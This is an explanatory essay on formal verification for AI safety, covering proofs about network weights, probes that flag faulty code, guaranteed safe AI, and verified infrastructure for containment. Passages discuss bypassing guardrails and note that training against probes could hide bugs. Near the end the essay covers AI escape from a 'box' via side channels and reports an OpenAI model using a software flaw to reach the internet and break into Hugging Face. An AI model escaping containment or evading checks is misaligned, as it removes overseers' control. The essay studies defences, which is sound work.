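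It is also uncertain whether extracted programs could do such tasks at all. Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance once someone has found the algorithm. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best, but would happily use it wherever it did. The experiments so far don't settle this, because they used small networks and tasks that already have short programs.

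Interpretability research on larger models often doesn't produce a program. Gross pointed out to Filan that much of the work on circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features shows which features are connected but not how to compute one from another. Gross thinks people should first retrain and simplify a messy system and learn what they can from it, instead of trying to verify it as it is. They should then have an AI write a new version that follows the same principles and is easier to prove things about.

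### Proving properties of the model itself

For a network that must stay in use, people can try to prove theorems about its weights. The compact proofs about small transformers do this, but their general arguments are on paper and don't account for rounding. *TorchLean* (2026) lets people state and check properties of neural networks inside Lean. It can represent both exact arithmetic and the limited precision of real computers, and it covers attention.

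*TorchLean* supports calculating with ranges. If an input x is between 0.9 and 1.1, then 2x − 1 is between 0.8 and 1.2. Simple ranges quickly become too wide, because the calculation doesn't track when two quantities depend on the same input. It gives x − x a range from −0.2 to 0.2, although the answer is always 0. *Affine* bounds avoid this by recording how each quantity depends on x. *TorchLean* can also check certificates in the style of a leading family of network verifiers, so a separate tool can search for good bounds without anyone having to trust it. The software that runs the network on a graphics chip is outside Lean and still has to be trusted.

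Even with better tools, researchers would still have to decide what to prove. Filan told Gross that it wasn't obvious which property of a large model would amount to safety. Gross suggested starting with a crude proxy. For example, a theorem could state how often, given random texts up to a certain length, the model produces output that a second model classifies as not being a recipe for a bomb. This wouldn't define safety, but a compact enough proof would show which parts of the model matter for the result, and people could use that to investigate how outputs that look safe differ from outputs that are safe.

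The choice of texts matters because nearly all random strings of tokens are gibberish. A model could answer almost all of them harmlessly and still give a harmful answer to every intelligible request for a bomb. A theorem with no exceptions would avoid this problem, but Gross expects such bounds to be much worse. Filan remarked that the plan seemed less likely to succeed because a compact proof would be so powerful, and Gross thought this pessimism was warranted.

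Some researchers are more hopeful about narrower guarantees. *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a keynote at the programming-languages conference PLDI, presented ways to certify properties such as whether a model generates secure code. According to its abstract, the certificates generalise better than benchmarks or *red teaming*, in which people try to make a model misbehave.

Guarantees about a model's behaviour can also be statistical. If 3,000 prompts drawn at random from a collection cause no failures, we can be 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand prompts in that collection would cause one, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. This helps predict how often ordinary users will have trouble, but not whether an attacker will succeed, because an attacker doesn't choose prompts at random and needs only one that works.

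According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a proof published by its scientist Apostol Vassilev builds on Gödel's incompleteness theorems and implies that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will make the AI system disregard them. The proof doesn't show how hard that prompt is to find. It concerns rules for a model's behaviour, so it doesn't prevent checking the code that the model produces. An attacker might prompt a model to write a malicious program, but that program would still need a valid proof to pass verification.

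### Signals of faulty code inside the model

A model's activations might also reveal that it is about to write a bug. The usual way to look for this is with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on activations. Researchers have a model write many programs, run tests on each, and record the activations h from when the model wrote it. They then fit a vector w and a number b so that

w · h + b

tends to be high for programs that fail and low for programs that pass. They can also use a sparse autoencoder and look for features that are more active when the model writes faulty code.

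Even a mediocre probe could save reviewers time. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 programs are faulty, and a probe flags 80 of those but also 180 of the 900 sound ones. Reviewers who read the 260 flagged programs carefully could find up to 80 faulty ones, while 260 programs chosen at random would include about 26. Reviewers could also use the probe's flags to decide which functions to verify first.

The other 740 programs in this example still include 20 faulty ones, and nothing distinguishes them from the rest. Lowering the threshold would catch more of them, but no threshold is guaranteed to catch them all. The probe learned a correlation from past programs, and that correlation may not hold for a new kind of task or a newer version of the model.

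The probe's accuracy also depends on the tests that label its training data. The database that regenerated its benchmark's values instead of storing them passed its tests, so it would have been labeled correct. And the probe can't detect a mistake that the model's activations don't represent, such as violating a requirement the model was never given.

A more basic difference is that a proof concerns only the program and its specification, while a probe's score depends on the state of the model. If a model wrote the same program in response to two different prompts, the scores could differ. Rewarding a model for low scores would be risky for the same reason, because training could change the activations without removing the bugs.

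### Guaranteed safe AI

A check on code doesn't directly cover an AI system that drives a vehicle or gives medical advice. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a family of approaches that aim to give such systems a quantitative safety guarantee. Each has three components:

- A *world model* describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* states which outcomes are acceptable.
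- A *verifier* establishes that the system satisfies the specification, as far as the world model is accurate.

The guarantee can be absolute, or it can be an upper limit on the probability that the system violates the specification. The world model can leave out most of the world as long as it covers every effect relevant to the specification. Where those effects are uncertain, it should make cautious assumptions.

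For example, an AI system might steer a delivery robot that can detect obstacles 5 metres away. The specification is that the robot must stop before it hits a stationary obstacle. The world model assumes that the robot reacts within half a second and then slows down by at least 2 metres per second every second. From a speed of v, it stops within

0.5v + v² / 4

metres. At 3.5 metres per second this is about 4.8 metres, so the specification holds if the robot never exceeds that speed. A small verified program can enforce the limit, and nobody needs to understand the neural network that chooses the route.

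On a wet floor, the robot might brake at only half the assumed deceleration. It would then need about 7.9 metres to stop, and would hit the obstacle even though the proof was correct. The specification also omits other kinds of harm, such as a person stepping back in surprise and falling down the stairs.

### Can anyone specify harm?

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* compares guaranteed safe AI to the way structural engineers already use models of the physical world to estimate the forces on a bridge. But the paper argues that guaranteed safe AI goes far beyond this practice by adding a formal safety specification, from which researchers hope to derive very strong guarantees. Even ordinary software often lacks a specification, which is the subject of Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* (Dodds, 2025).

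Biology is a particularly hard case. Tegmark and Omohundro propose proving that a new molecule is safe for people, which would require a world model that predicts the molecule's effects on the human body. Hatfield-Dodds objects that biologists don't understand the body nearly well enough. For instance, about 40% of "the RNA is just unknown", and some of it assembles itself into rectangles in the gut for no known reason. An accurate model would also require quantum chemistry on a scale far beyond what is possible now.

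Omohundro has replied to critics that proving something about a physical system doesn't always require simulating it. The example is a weight on a spring, where the force is proportional to the distance x from the resting point. The equation of motion is

ma = −kx

where m is the mass, a the acceleration and k the stiffness of the spring. The energy E = ½mv² + ½kx² never changes, because its rate of change is v(ma + kx), which is zero. The distance x therefore never exceeds √(2E/k), however long the weight keeps moving. With an energy of 2 joules and a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, the weight always stays within 20 centimetres of its resting point.

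The energy serves the same purpose here as the invariant in `Largest`, letting one short argument cover any number of steps. This is a good answer to the objection that the world is too complicated to simulate, but not to the objection about biology, because nobody has the equations needed to derive an invariant there. Even for the spring, the result fails if someone pushes the weight.

Another response is to write a rule about something easier to define than the harm itself. A DNA synthesiser can't test whether a sequence is dangerous to people, but it can refuse every sequence that closely matches a list of known pathogens. Manipulation is at least as hard to define, and Tegmark and Omohundro would instead require proof that a human is behind each social media account. These rules are precise enough to verify and would make some attacks harder. But a pathogen might not be on the list, and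 a real person can post messages that an AI system wrote.

### Securing the software around the model

Omohundro distinguishes between verifying that an AI system behaves well and verifying the infrastructure around it. Proofs about the hardware could put firm limits on an AI system's use of computing power and its ability to copy itself. Omohundro expects AI to make such proofs quick and cheap to produce. Hatfield-Dodds also supports using AI to develop verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for other work on AI safety.

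Several projects have moved in this direction. The *Safeguarded AI programme thesis*, from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), now describes a programme that funds long-term research on AI-enabled formal methods, and teams that apply current methods to important real-world problems. A newsletter about guaranteed safe AI became *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2025) and turned explicitly to AI security. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, ranks the formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. It predicts that proofs will secure many vulnerable components but will not eliminate every risk.

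ARIA's 2026 cybersecurity call is for projects that build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main properties. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that the call's premise is that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". The paper also describes Keystone, a project that ARIA funds through the call. Keystone involves researchers at Imperial College London and EPFL in Switzerland, and concerns the software that runs a trained language model for its users.

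Mathematically, a trained model is a function. The software that serves the model takes shortcuts to calculate this function quickly for many people at once. It processes their requests together, and when two texts begin the same way, it reuses the calculations for the shared part. A mistake in these steps could give one user an answer based on another user's text. The Keystone team wants to prove that the fast software implements the original function. That function is a precise specification, so nobody has to understand the weights to verify that the software meets it, and the theorem would hold equally well for a model that gives dangerous advice.

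Verified software could also help contain a model. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (2025) argues that the prospect of superintelligent AI could justify much more protection for infrastructure such as the power grid than ordinary threats do. It also defends the old idea of keeping an AI system in a "box", with proofs about its interfaces to the outside world. It concedes that a superintelligent system could probably still escape through side channels, which the proofs would not cover. Current systems have used simpler routes, such as the software flaw that let an OpenAI model reach the internet and break into Hugging Face. Proofs about the surrounding software are meant to rule out such flaws.
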